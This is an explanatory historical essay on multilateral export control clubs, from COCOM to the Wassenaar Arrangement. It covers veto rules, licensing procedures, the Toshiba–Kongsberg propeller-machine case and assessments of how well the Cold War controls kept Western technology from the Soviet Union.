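# From COCOM to the Wassenaar Arrangement: admitting former adversaries to export control clubs

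## What an export control club does

An export control club is a group of supplier states that agree on which goods to restrict and share information about their sales. Each member issues its own export licences under its own law, and its commitments to the club are political rather than legally binding. The clubs cover weapons and dual-use goods, which are products, software and know-how with both civilian and military uses, such as machine tools, lasers and fast computers. The United States and its allies set up the first club in 1949 to keep such goods from the Soviet Union and its allies. Later clubs have admitted states whose purchases the United States and its allies used to restrict, including Russia. What happens to the restrictions when a club admits such a state?

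The 1949 club was COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. Its members, which eventually included Japan, Australia and the NATO countries except Iceland, restricted sales to the Soviet bloc and China. COCOM closed in 1994, and 33 states founded its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, in 1996. The Arrangement keeps common lists of conventional arms and dual-use goods. It now has 42 members, according to its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025).

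Three other clubs deal with weapons of mass destruction. GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2002), a review by the US Congress's audit office, traces each to particular events. The Nuclear Suppliers Group dates from 1975, the year after India exploded a nuclear device. The Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological items, followed in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran. The Missile Technology Control Regime began in 1987 in response to new missile programmes.

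### Why one supplier's refusal achieves little

A five-axis machine tool is a computer-controlled cutting machine that moves along three straight axes and around two rotary ones at once, so it can finish a complicated shape without anyone stopping it to reposition the metal. Factories use them to make aircraft parts and moulds for shoe soles. Arms makers need precision machine tools to make quiet submarine propellers and parts of nuclear weapons.

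Suppose only two countries, A and B, make five-axis machines, and a shipyard in a third country wants one. A refuses to sell because it suspects the shipyard builds submarines, but B sells the machine. The shipyard gets its propellers, and A's manufacturer loses the order to B's.

If B is outside the club, its sale is called backfilling, because an outsider is supplying what the members refuse to sell. If B is a member, the sale is called undercutting, because one member has approved a sale that another refused. A club can make rules about undercutting, but its rules do not bind outsiders. Members can press an outside B to hold back or invite it to join, and GAO found officials of member governments divided over such invitations. Some wanted every supplier country inside the club so that it would be held to the common standards. Others expected that these countries would fail the membership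 criteria and that admitting them would weaken a group that depends on like-minded members. India, one of the possible new suppliers that worried officials at the time, has since joined Wassenaar.

A's refusal has a little effect even when B sells. *Export Controls—International Coordination* (Casey 2023), a study for the US Congress, points out that the refusal reduces supply and so may raise the price the buyer pays. The harm to A can also grow with time, because customers come to see its firms as unreliable and the restricted country may build its own industry. The US Defense Department concluded in 2007 that this had happened with American controls on space technology, though some analysts dispute the finding.

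In *Critical Technology Assessment of Five Axis Simultaneous Control Machine Tools*, Watts, Bolton and Miller (2009) surveyed American producers of these machines for the US Commerce Department. The producers reported losing $95.8 million in sales to export controls between 2005 and 2008, with one company accounting for $65 million of that. Most of the lost sales would have been to customers in China and Russia, and German and French firms often made the sale instead. These are the producers' own estimates, and the producers had an interest in looser rules.

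Refusals explain little of the loss. The department refused only three of the 217 applications it processed for all destinations from 2001 to 2007. Delay explains more. An American licence for China took about three and a half months on average, while Swiss firms waited two to four weeks, and some European makers advertised at trade shows that their customers could avoid the American wait. But other European and Japanese firms waited about three months for China, so delay alone can hardly explain the orders that went to Germany and France. American exporters also complained of burdensome licence conditions. The business moved even though Germany, France and Switzerland all belonged to Wassenaar and had agreed to control the same machines. By then China was also making five-axis mills about as accurate as American ones.

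### A controlled sale, step by step

Members of an export control club agree on a control list of items that they undertake to license before export. Each entry describes an item by its technical properties. The milling machines in the Commerce Department study, for example, were controlled if they could coordinate five or more axes at once. The list binds a member's exporters only after that member writes it into national law, and members do so at different speeds. GAO found that the European Union adopted Wassenaar's December 2000 changes within three months, while the United States took fifteen months to adopt them all.

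A manufacturer with a foreign order for a listed item applies to its own government for a licence to export it. Officials look at the buyer, the stated use and the risk that someone will divert it to another use. Several ministries usually have a say. American agencies had 39 days to decide, but the count paused whenever they needed more information or could not agree. Decisions on five-axis machines took an average of 70 calendar days.

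The government then approves the export, perhaps with conditions, or refuses it. The founding text of the Wassenaar Arrangement (1996) makes this decision the "sole responsibility" of each member. This rule is called national discretion, and it means that other members cannot reverse the decision.

A member that refuses a licence for a listed item is supposed to send the others a denial notice. For the more sensitive goods on the Wassenaar list, the notice identifies the item, the quantity, the buyer and any intermediaries, the stated use and the reason for the refusal. Members should send it within 30 days if possible and within 60 at the latest. For the rest of the dual-use list, which GAO put at over three-quarters of the items, members report refusals only twice a year, in totals that show the destination country but not the buyer.

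The notices are meant to stop a buyer who has been refused by one member from trying the others until one agrees. The chair of one club told GAO that even a month's delay in sending a notice gave a buyer more than enough time to do this. Some refusals also never produce a notice, because Australia, France and Japan informally discouraged exporters from applying for licences they would probably not get, which left no application to report on.

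Suppose now that A and B both belong to Wassenaar, that the machine is on the more sensitive part of the list, and that A refuses to let it be sold to the shipyard on 1 March. A has until 30 April to tell the other members. If B approves an essentially identical sale on 1 May, it has until 30 June to tell them. A may learn of the undercutting four months after its own refusal, when the machine is already in the shipyard. *The Reincarnation of CoCom* (Lipson 1999), a study of how Wassenaar came about, also argues that the rule has an effect only if members consult before the sale, and that notice after the sale is worth little.

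The nuclear, missile and chemical clubs have a stronger rule. Under their "no undercut" policies, B should consult A before approving a similar sale, although B may still go ahead. In COCOM, B would have needed every other member to agree. In 2002 GAO found that the nuclear, missile and chemical clubs did not collect information on approved licences, which made it hard to check whether members followed the policy.

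### Two powers that share the name of veto

People commonly use "the veto" for two different powers. An export veto lets a member stop another member's individual sale. COCOM's rule gave each member this power, but Wassenaar does not. A list veto lets a member stop a change to the common control list. Members of both clubs have had this power, because both took decisions on the list by unanimity or consensus.

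Under an export veto, a member can sell a listed item to a target state (a state the controls are meant to keep goods from) only if every other member consents. If sixteen of COCOM's seventeen members favoured a sale and one objected, the objection blocked it. Refusal was the default, so a member that wanted to trade had to persuade all the others.

A list veto protects the existing list. If 41 Wassenaar members want to control a new kind of machine and one objects, the club's rules require no licence for it. One member can also keep an old item on the list, so both strict and lenient members can use the veto. Around 2002, the United States resisted other members' efforts to remove or revise the measure Wassenaar used to control fast computers. State Department officials worried that some countries would take items off their national lists if the resistance continued without good reason.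 Other American officials told GAO that they valued the consensus rule because it kept a club from adopting proposals that the United States opposed.

When each government makes its own licensing decisions, though, a veto over changes to the list is more useful to a lenient member than to a strict one. A strict member can keep an old item on the list, but the others can still license it freely, whereas a lenient member that blocks a new item leaves all the others without a common rule for it. This advantage grows when technology changes quickly, because a list that members cannot extend covers a shrinking share of the important technology.

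*Dual-use and arms trade controls*, in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), records that a Russian veto prevented agreement on several additions to the Wassenaar list in 2025. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) reports that the European Union added items Russia had blocked to its own list that September, including quantum technology and advanced computing circuits. Wassenaar members still agreed in December 2025 to revise the entries on lasers and cameras and to remove certain temperature sensors.

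A veto over the list cannot stop a government from controlling an item by itself, and national discretion protects strict governments as much as lenient ones. But a government that controls an item alone is back in A's position, and its control works only to the extent that the other suppliers adopt it too.

### Who may join, and whom the controls are aimed at

The political scientist Robert Keohane distinguished restricted institutions from conditionally open ones, and both Lipson and Casey apply the distinction to export controls. A restricted institution limits membership to chosen states with shared interests or similar political systems. A conditionally open one in principle admits any state that accepts its conditions. COCOM was a restricted institution with named targets, whereas Wassenaar and the three other current clubs are conditionally open and formally name no targets.

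A restricted club like COCOM could hardly admit its main target, because its members would then have no reason to meet. A conditionally open club such as Wassenaar can admit a former adversary without changing its rules. Wassenaar's founding text says the arrangement is not directed against any state or group of states. It lists factors to consider for applicants, including whether the state produces arms or industrial equipment, whether it adheres to the main non-proliferation treaties, and whether its export controls are "fully effective".

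The two types differ less in practice. Casey notes that politics has influenced admissions, and every existing Wassenaar member must agree to admit a new one. Wassenaar's lack of named targets is also partly a formality, because in its first years the United States insisted that members have national policies against military sales to Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea.

Under Wassenaar's founding text, members report approvals and refusals of dual-use sales only when the buyer is in a non-member state, so once a former target joins, they no longer have to tell each other about such sales to it. Each government can still require a licence. Russia joined in 1996, but American firms still needed a licence to sell it a five-axis machine from 2001 to 2007. Admission therefore left each government to set its own restrictions on Russia, while giving Russia a veto over the common control list. The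 founding text has no procedure for expelling a member, and because every decision requires consensus, a member could presumably block its own removal.

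## How COCOM worked, 1949–1994

COCOM operated for more than four decades without a treaty. American, British and French officials worked out its framework with other western European governments in 1949, and the committee began work in January 1950. It is doubtful whether they ever wrote down an agreement, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), part of a study for the US Congress. Members had no legal duty even to attend. They kept their working procedures as footnotes to the control lists, as Raanan notes in *For Whom the Bell Tolls* (1991).

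### Members, staff and secrecy

The United States, Britain, France, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg started the committee. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined within months, Portugal in 1952, and Japan, Greece and Turkey in 1953. Spain followed in the 1980s and Australia by 1990, bringing the total to seventeen. Sweden and Switzerland, which could supply some of the listed goods, stayed out to protect their neutrality but cooperated informally and somewhat unpredictably.

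The committee met in Paris and had a small office there. Its *Record of Discussion on the Budget and Finances of the Coordinating Committee* (1960) puts total spending for 1959 at 41 million old francs, or 410,000 of the new francs France had just introduced. The French government provided the rooms, the US State Department employed some of the staff, and several members lent diplomats. The Italian delegate thought COCOM resembled a "permanent diplomatic conference" more than an international organisation. The office was still small in the 1980s, when it had a staff of 14, according to the encyclopedia entry *Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls*.

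The US government kept COCOM's existence secret until 1953. Casey writes that it disclosed the committee then because members of Congress were complaining that the allies did too little to control exports. The committee never published its lists, but an outsider could reconstruct most of the industrial list by taking the published American list and removing the items that only the United States controlled. As late as December 1978, a British minister told Parliament that the members' understanding barred them from disclosing which countries it covered (Hansard 1978).

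Secrecy protected governments from criticism at home, especially from the left, and made Soviet retaliation less likely. West German officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that COCOM would probably collapse if it became a formal organisation, because France and others would refuse to acknowledge it publicly.

### The three lists

COCOM kept a munitions list, an atomic energy list and an industrial list. Members seldom argued about the first two, which covered weapons, reactors and nuclear materials. The committee spent most of its time on the industrial list, which covered dual-use goods. In the 1970s that list had three parts. Members could sell items in the first part to a target state only with the committee's permission, and items in the second up to a fixed quantity. They could sell items in the third part freely, provided they monitored how the buyer used them and told the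 committee.

By 1990 the committee also had three levels of control, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1990). At the lowest level, each member decided alone and reported its sales to the others, so COCOM already allowed national discretion for simpler goods. At the middle level, the committee reviewed each sale with a presumption of approval, and a member that objected had to show why. The top level, called general exception, required unanimous consent. Minicomputers and mainframes that processed less than 54 megabits of data per second were at the lowest level, those that processed up to 78 megabits were at the middle level, and faster machines were at the top. Personal computers with a 386 processor, which were ordinary office machines by then, were also at the top level.

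The embargo list had 86 items in November 1949 and 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. Members cut it heavily in 1954 and 1958, to 118 items. It had 149 in 1976 and, by Raanan's account, 78 in 1990. Researchers pieced together many of these figures from national lists and interviews. The number of entries is also a poor measure of how much members controlled. When the United States rewrote its own list in COCOM's format in 1978, the list shrank from more than 700 entries to about 200 without freeing any kind of product from control, according to a government report in *Export Administration Act* (1978), a House Committee on International Relations hearing record.

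Members reviewed the lists every three or four years for most of COCOM's history. They looked for three kinds of goods: those used mainly to develop, make or use arms, those that could reveal militarily important technology, and those of military importance that the target states lacked. A member had to submit its proposals four months before a review began, and the others could submit counterproposals until 45 days before. The review took about ten months. If a product had been in commercial use in the West for five years, a proposal to free it counted as approved unless another member submitted a counterproposal, which made it easier to remove items.

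Otherwise, every change needed unanimous agreement, so in practice changes were small. At one early review of about 120 items, the members removed five and added five that the United States had proposed, but could not agree on five others in electronics, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*.

In 1987 a panel of the US National Academies proposed ending the unanimity rule for removing items from the control list. The panel argued in *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* that governments that no longer believed in a control would pretend to support it and then enforce it laxly.

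### One request, from the firm to the committee

Suppose that in 1977 a French firm wants to sell a Soviet institute a computer system that is on the embargoed part of the industrial list. The firm applies to the French government. If officials oppose the sale, the application fails. If they support it, they ask COCOM for an exception, which is permission to make one sale of a listed item. If the system contains American parts, the firm may also need a licence from the US Commerce Department.

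The other members' delegates send the request to their capitals. In Washington it goes to a working group of officials from the State, Defense, Commerce, Energy and Treasury departments, with the CIA advising. If they disagree, the request goes to more senior officials. The officials also ask whether the Soviet Union could get something similar outside COCOM. The committee mainly considers the risk that someone will divert the machine to a significant military use.

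COCOM delegates met every week to consider requests. They were supposed to decide within 18 days, but undecided cases automatically got two more weeks, and France could then allow further extensions a week at a time. Members could ask for a less powerful machine or for visits to the site after the sale. In one case the visit never took place, and the United States told the exporting country's government that it would not approve a similar sale again.

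France can issue the licence unless a member objects, in which case the committee refuses the request. In 1977 the United States blocked a similar sale of a $1.7 million computer system. American officials said that the Soviet users did important strategic work for the armed forces.

### The export veto in rule and in practice

Official sources agree that COCOM members could veto each other's exports, although COCOM's decisions had no legal force and some accounts say there was no veto. The President's report printed by the House Committee on International Relations states that unanimity gave each member "a right to deny an exception request". The Congressional Research Service's *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls* (2006) describes COCOM's consensus as a veto over other members' exports, and adds that the United States was the member most likely to use it. Consensus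 meant only that no member dissented, as the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) explains.

In practice, a COCOM member could still go ahead with a sale after a refusal, under a "national interest exception". A State Department official told the Office of Technology Assessment that members had done this about twelve times in thirty years. The United States objected to 30 requests in 1977 alone, so the great majority of objections must have held.

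Governments sometimes avoided a veto by deciding that a doubtful sale did not need the committee's approval, or by settling the matter directly with other governments at the highest level. The Office of Technology Assessment considered this far more common than open defiance, but nobody published a count.

### Requests under détente

Requests for exceptions grew in the 1970s during détente, the easing of tension between the United States and the Soviet Union. The Office of Technology Assessment reproduces these figures:

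| Year | All requests | American requests | Approved | Refused | Withdrawn | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 567 | 1,243 | 12 | 16 | 109 |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 798 | 1,646 | 22 | 36 | 94 |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 457 | 884 | 36 | 36 | 101 |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 419 | 836 | 31 | 44 | 176 |

The President's report gives a lower figure for 1975, a record 1,276 new requests. Cases carried over from 1974 account for only about a hundred of the difference. By either count, the committee handled fewer than 2,000 requests in its busiest year of this period.

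The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, not adjusted for inflation. This was still less than 1 per cent of the members' exports to the target states, because most of that trade was in goods that COCOM did not list. In 1977 West German firms received the most approvals by value, $64 million, compared with $55 million for American firms. Poland was the destination in the most approved cases (210), while the Soviet Union received the largest value ($78 million).

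The United States was both the strictest member and the most frequent applicant. It made between 39 and 44 per cent of the requests for exceptions from 1974 to 1977, probably because American firms led the world in computers, which made up more than half the value of approved exceptions. The committee refused no American requests in those years, while the United States was responsible for 30 of the 31 refusals in 1977.

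The veto affected more sales than the few it formally blocked, because members also withdrew requests and changed many others to satisfy an objector. Some sales never reached Paris. GAO found that from 1987 to 1989 the US government formally rejected only $32 million of licence applications for the Soviet Union, but returned $978 million of them without a decision, which also stopped the sales. Many of these applications were for goods that needed a general exception, which the United States did not allow for the Soviet Union for most of the decade.

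### No exceptions for the Soviet Union

The United States adopted this "no exceptions" policy in 1980, in response to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The policy exempted some goods, such as certain medical equipment and spare parts for earlier sales. It was formally an American policy, but the National Academies panel writes that the United States persuaded its allies to adopt it. They had little choice, because the United States would have objected to any other member's request for an exception, as GAO points out. The policy lasted until May 1989, after the Soviet withdrawal. From June to December of that year, approvals at the top level came to only about $1.3 million.

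The United States had much less power over goods that were not on the list, because any ally could veto a new item. After the invasion, the United States proposed an embargo on turnkey projects (complete plants delivered ready to run) worth more than $100 million. After Poland's government imposed martial law in 1981, the United States proposed adding oil and gas equipment to the list. The National Academies panel cites both as examples of proposals that allies usually resisted.

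The same veto had frustrated the United States in 1962, when it wanted to stop sales of large steel pipe for an oil pipeline from the Soviet Union to eastern Europe. It took the proposal to NATO because it knew Britain would not agree in COCOM. West Germany gave in to American pressure and made its firms cancel signed contracts. Britain ignored the NATO decision, and Italy and Japan also sold pipe.

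### What held the members together

The members agreed on the basic threat. Officials in Bonn and Paris who complained about COCOM in 1979 still accepted that the West should not sell military technology to communist states, and said they would restrict it even without COCOM. The committee also kept each government informed of what the others would refuse to sell, so each had less reason to fear that others were secretly undercutting it. Japan, which wanted to treat its two communist neighbours evenly, could use the list as a convenient excuse to refuse when either asked for sensitive goods.

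In the early years the members also depended on American aid. In 1949 western Europe received almost $6.3 billion of it, while its imports from and exports to eastern Europe totalled about $1.8 billion. Under the Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act of 1951, known as the Battle Act, countries that sold embargoed goods to the Soviet bloc risked losing American military, economic and financial aid.

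The United States never carried out its threat to stop aid. The act let the President continue aid if stopping it would clearly harm American security, and he could justify this by citing COCOM's approval of an exception. The absence of penalties therefore does not show that the allies always complied. The State Department published details of the excused sales each year, which may have discouraged some. By 1955 trade with eastern Europe exceeded American aid. Aid may help explain why governments joined COCOM, but it can hardly explain why they stayed for almost four decades after that.

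The Commerce Department claimed authority over the re-export of American goods even after they had left the country, so a French firm that wanted to resell an American computer to Poland had to apply to Washington as if it were an American firm. The United States also controlled exports by American companies' foreign subsidiaries. These rules applied to firms in Sweden and Switzerland, whose governments had never joined COCOM but whose industries used American parts. A firm that ignored the rules risked losing its American supplies.

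It is less clear how well the rules worked. The President's report of 1978 called evasion rare. The National Academies panel examined data on the question and concluded in 1987 that foreign firms in COCOM countries often ignored the requirement, especially when the American content was small. It added that this did not lead to goods reaching the Soviet bloc so long as the firm's own government enforced COCOM's rules. The re-export controls therefore mattered most where a government was lax or outside COCOM, which was also where the United States had the least help enforcing them.

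### What the allies objected to

The allies had more trade to lose. West Germany sent about a third of its machine-tool exports to communist countries, according to *The East-West Trade Policies of America's CoCom Allies*, another chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's study. In 1976 the West German government claimed that trade with the East supported 300,000 jobs.

American delays were a constant complaint. GAO studied 76 requests from 1977 and found that the United States postponed its answer more often and for longer than other members. Some of the American officials involved did not know there was a deadline.

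Many Europeans suspected commercial motives behind American objections. In 1973 a West German company agreed on the economic terms of a nuclear power plant in Soviet Kaliningrad. The United States and Britain objected in COCOM in January 1975 because the Soviet government had not accepted international inspections. West Germany feared that the United States might stop supplying it with enriched uranium, and in March 1976 it announced the end of the project, citing a dispute over electricity for West Berlin. Others blamed the American objections and noted that the American firm Westinghouse had reportedly wanted the contract.

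In 1978 the United States stopped the American firm Sperry-Univac from selling a computer to the Soviet news agency TASS. It reversed the decision in April 1979, but the contract eventually went to a French company, so at least in this case American strictness helped a competitor. The National Academies panel later looked for evidence that the United States had used the exception process to win business unfairly and found none. The panel was American, but it sharply criticised other parts of US policy.

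Re-export controls caused the most lasting resentment, because other governments saw them as an intrusion on their sovereignty. Britain passed a law to block such claims of foreign jurisdiction, and in February 1986 the European Parliament urged other member states to do the same. French industrialists said in 1990 that the American rules had led foreign firms to design American components out of their products, according to the National Academies' *Panel Foreign Fact-Finding Mission Reports*. This put those products further beyond the reach of American licensing.

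Even so, the allies disagreed about the unanimity rule. British officials told the same mission that they wanted to keep it because only consensus put all exporters on an equal footing. French officials supported consensus for drawing up a new list, but doubted that COCOM could really change if one member could block the other sixteen. In 1979, French officials had said they would prefer general guidelines, with each government deciding its own cases. "We want to be able to judge for ourselves," one of them told the Office of Technology Assessment. When the members agreed to disband COCOM in November 1993, they adopted national discretion for all their exports.

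## How well COCOM kept technology from the Soviet Union

COCOM's reputation for tight control rests largely on the export veto, but members could veto only the sales that a government submitted to COCOM in Paris, and a government knew only what its exporters told it. Each member checked its own exporters, and some barely had the staff to do so. In the late 1980s, the US Commerce Department's licensing office had 488 officials, Japan had 34 inspectors for COCOM's rules, and Norway had six officials for all its licensing, according to figures collected in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel 1989). COCOM's most famous failure involved companies in Japan and Norway. COCOM had no penalties for a member that let a forbidden sale through.

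### The Toshiba–Kongsberg sale

In autumn 1979 a Soviet trade agency asked Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm, to find a supplier of computer-controlled milling machines. The firm approached Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba. According to *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (Wicken 1988), a study for the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies, Toshiba Machine agreed to supply four machines for $17 million. Each was two storeys high, weighed 100 to 120 tonnes and could cut ship propellers up to 11 metres across. The machines moved along nine axes at once, while COCOM's limit for sales to the Soviet bloc was two.

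The Soviet buyers wanted Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, Norway's state-owned arms maker, to supply the control units, the computers that steer the cutting. Kongsberg, whose data division was losing money and faced closure, signed a contract worth about $2 million on 24 April 1981. Bernard John Green, the British salesman who led its negotiators, later said that Kongsberg would not have won the order if it had kept to the rules. C. Itoh, a large trading house, took over the export from Wako Koeki, which Japanese officials were already watching because it traded with Vietnam.

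Both manufacturers lied to their own governments. Toshiba Machine applied to export a different model with only two axes and said it was for an electricity utility in Leningrad. Kongsberg declared the two-axis version of its controller, which COCOM allowed, and labelled the equipment as spare parts, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case*. Customs officers in both countries relied on the paperwork. The machines reached Leningrad's Baltic Shipyard in 1983 and early 1984, and staff from both companies went there to install them and train the operators. Toshiba Machine also sold the Soviet Union four five-axis propeller machines, disguised as drilling machines, for $10.7 million.

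Most smugglers sent goods through a third country, but these companies shipped openly to the Soviet Union. This made American officials suspect that such sales were routine. In October 1987 the Norwegian police reported that Kongsberg had sold the Soviet Union 141 control units since 1974, 112 of them in violation of COCOM's rules.

That count overstates the damage. It includes about 30 units from before 1976, when the rules were unclear, and the police did not blame Kongsberg for those. Another 55 controlled three axes, a type that governments usually licensed on request, but Kongsberg had not asked. Wicken identifies 17 units that gave Soviet factories more than COCOM would have accepted, including the four for Toshiba's machines.

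### The French machines

Toshiba Machine had turned down earlier Soviet requests but reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling the Soviet Union similar equipment, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno 2025), a study of COCOM's lessons for present controls on China. French officials defended the sales by saying that the machines were only "slightly above" the limits, that détente was in fashion and that COCOM did not work very well anyway.

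Between 1974 and 1976 Kongsberg supplied controls for five-axis machines that the French company Ratier-Forest sold to the Baltic Shipyard and to a shipyard in Kiev. The United States and Britain argued in COCOM in 1976 that the embargo covered these machines. France replied that it disagreed and so had not submitted the sale. Its position may have been defensible, since the rules then perhaps covered only older controllers without a programmable computer. The rules were clear by 1981, yet Kongsberg knowingly supplied ten more five-axis units for French machines.

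Cyril Bath, an American machine-tool maker, lost an order because of another French sale. In 1976 it applied to sell the Soviet Union ten metal-forming presses. The US government refused, then changed its mind because France could supply similar presses, and later took the case to COCOM. Investigators found that French exporters had already sold such presses without asking COCOM. France would not admit this, so COCOM refused the American request. Wrubel writes that the United States generally overlooked its allies' evasions before the Toshiba case, for fear that pressure would break up COCOM.

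### Discovery and punishment

Neither Japanese nor Norwegian export officials discovered the Toshiba–Kongsberg sale. Wako Koeki had dismissed its Moscow representative, Hitori Kumagai, who reportedly demanded money to keep quiet. When Toshiba refused to pay, he wrote to COCOM in December 1985. But Pentagon officials said they had pieced the case together from clues. By either account, the machines had been working for at least a year when the sale was discovered.

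The governments then moved slowly. Japan began a full investigation only after the US defence secretary pressed his Japanese counterpart directly. The United States told Norway about the case in January 1987, and newspapers reported it that spring. Norway's defence minister said his government had been sceptical at first because earlier American accusations had proved unfounded.

Japan arrested two Toshiba Machine employees, barred the company from trade with the Soviet bloc for a year, and barred C. Itoh from exporting machine tools there for three months. The president of Toshiba Machine resigned, as did the chairman and president of the parent company, although investigators found no evidence that the parent had known of the sale. Japan raised the maximum prison sentence for breaking its export law from three years to five and planned to increase its inspectors from 34 to 80. Nearly three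 years after the scandal, the National Academies found that Japan was committed to much more rigorous controls than before.

Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company, including its Moscow office. Prosecutors first charged only Green, and only with giving the Trade Ministry false information, because breaking COCOM's rules was not a crime in Norway. The government promised a law against it.

Members of Congress smashed Toshiba radios with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. The Senate voted to ban all imports from Toshiba and Kongsberg for two to five years. The Reagan administration objected that the ban would make allies less willing to take part in COCOM. IBM, Hewlett-Packard and other American companies that depended on Toshiba's products also lobbied against it.

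The law Congress passed in 1988 was milder. According to Marks in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, it banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg for three years, but Toshiba Machine's parent company lost only its business with the US government for that period. American re-export controls had not helped in this case because the machines contained no American goods or technology.

### Whether the machines made submarines quieter

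The US Navy found Soviet submarines mainly by listening for them, so quieter propellers made them harder to find. One Pentagon official estimated that the sale had advanced Soviet propellers by seven to ten years. He expected the United States to spend $25–30 billion over the next 15 to 20 years to make up for it, although other estimates of the cost were as low as $1 billion. Some politicians said the machines had cut the submarines' noise to a twentieth of its previous level. They cited a noisy Soviet submarine that American boats had followed to port and that was much quieter when it next went to sea.

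The US Navy's own leaders gave other explanations. Navy Secretary John Lehman put much of the blame on John Walker, a navy warrant officer whose spy ring sold secrets to the Soviet Union for 17 years. Walker revealed how well the United States could track submarines and where its listening equipment was. Wrubel argues that Soviet buyers began looking for propeller machines because of this information. If so, the spying and the machines contributed to the same improvement in Soviet submarines, and it makes little sense to hold only one of them responsible.

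Soviet designers had also made steady progress. Norway's defence research institute estimated that many small changes had halved the noise about every three years since the late 1960s. At that rate, submarines would become twenty times quieter in about 13 years without any sudden breakthrough. The timing also makes it less likely that the Toshiba machines were the main cause. Norway's chief of defence named the Oscar class among the quieter submarines, and the first Oscar appeared in 1981, two years before the machines arrived. But the French machines had been in Leningrad since the mid-1970s, so Western machine tools may still have helped.

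Wicken infers from Norwegian military assessments that most of a nuclear submarine's noise came from its engines and pumps rather than its propeller. Norwegian and American experts thought Soviet workers could already finish a quiet propeller by hand, as American yards still largely did. With the new machines, the shipyard could make many more quiet propellers. The Soviet Union had about 300 submarines, so faster production could have made the fleet quieter years sooner. The Norwegian government considered this the real military harm.

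Wicken worked from public sources, because the noise measurements were secret. Still, his explanation fits the known facts better than the claim that four machines produced a twentyfold improvement. Those four may not have made submarine propellers. By June 1987 American officials believed that the shipyard used Toshiba's five-axis machines for submarines and the larger nine-axis ones for aircraft carriers.

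### Spies and front companies

The Soviet Union used spies as well as dishonest manufacturers to acquire Western technology. In 1963 the KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service, set up Directorate T for this purpose. By the early 1980s about 1,000 KGB agents around the world were working on this, including 100 at the embassy in Tokyo and some 60 at a consulate near Silicon Valley. The KGB placed agents in Western firms, bribed customs officials and set up front companies. One Soviet programme collected single pieces of equipment and blueprints for designers to copy, while another sought manufacturing and test equipment for arms factories.

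A front company could order a controlled machine, supposedly for use in the West, and then send it on to the Soviet Union. Sweden, Austria and Switzerland were important routes. To prevent this, a COCOM member could ask the buyer's government to promise in a certificate that nobody would re-export the goods without permission. But members asked only a handful of non-member countries for these certificates, and few investigated the buyers. The National Academies panel concluded in 1987 that exports through third countries were the weakest part of the system.

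In *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, Galeev and Sastry cite the Bruchhausen case of 1977–80, in which smugglers supplied semiconductor technology, and the 1983 diversion of an American VAX computer. They write that both directly helped Soviet missile and aerospace design, but that neither provoked a response like the one to Toshiba.

Other important technology reached the Soviet Union with official approval. The Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell machines for making precision ball bearings, and the machines probably helped Soviet engineers improve missile guidance. The mistake was the decision to allow the sale, so better policing would not have prevented it.

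### Estimates of the effect

Even imperfect controls could be useful. NATO relied on better technology to make up for the Soviet bloc's larger forces, so a delay of even a few years could matter. In 1976, a group led by J. Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments reported to the US Defense Department that no control could hold technology back for long. The group recommended concentrating on "lead time", the number of years the United States was ahead. Several officials and scholars tried to judge how much Soviet acquisitions had reduced that lead, or how much the controls had preserved it.

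The best-known figure comes from John McMahon, the CIA's deputy director, who said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence services had obtained some 75 per cent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. This is a poor measure of COCOM's performance because it leaves out everything the Soviet Union tried and failed to get. If COCOM had blocked every open sale, the share from intelligence would have been higher. McMahon also counted information that Soviet officers had gathered openly, and his items ranged from plans to finished hardware, which makes a percentage hard to interpret.

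A second estimate comes from the US Defense Department, which used the Farewell documents, Directorate T papers that a Soviet source code-named Farewell gave to the West. The department calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. The documents were good evidence of what Soviet agencies wanted and obtained, but not of how many years each acquisition saved, which the department had to judge for itself. The department also favoured strict controls and had an interest in showing that leaks did great harm. Soviet engineers' own work may account for some of the change.

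Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Defense Department's export control work, gave a more favourable estimate in 1978. He thought controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. But he was judging a programme he had run, and he did not say how much of the lead came from the controls. His figure is also hard to reconcile with the Farewell estimate, which implies a lead of well over five years in 1978. The two estimates cover slightly different fields, but the gap between them suggests that officials could not reliably measure the lead, let alone COCOM's contribution to it.

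Philip Hanson, a scholar of Soviet trade, concluded in 1981 that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development because it delayed progress. A year later, the CIA reported that weak enforcement had let the Soviet Union catch up faster than expected in using integrated circuits in weapons. That makes a long delay in electronics less likely, though the controls may still have made catching up more expensive.

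### Obtaining technology and using it

Lind and Mastanduno accept that the controls probably helped the West stay ahead, but argue that the Soviet economy was a bigger obstacle. The Soviet Union obtained much of the technology it wanted and then struggled to use it. Factory managers had to meet production quotas, and installing a new process could make them fall short. They answered to planners, so they had little reason to respond to customers or competitors. Factories had few direct links with each other, which made it hard to find parts and suppliers for unfamiliar equipment. By the time Soviet engineers had copied a Western product and built a plant to make it, Western companies had developed a better one.

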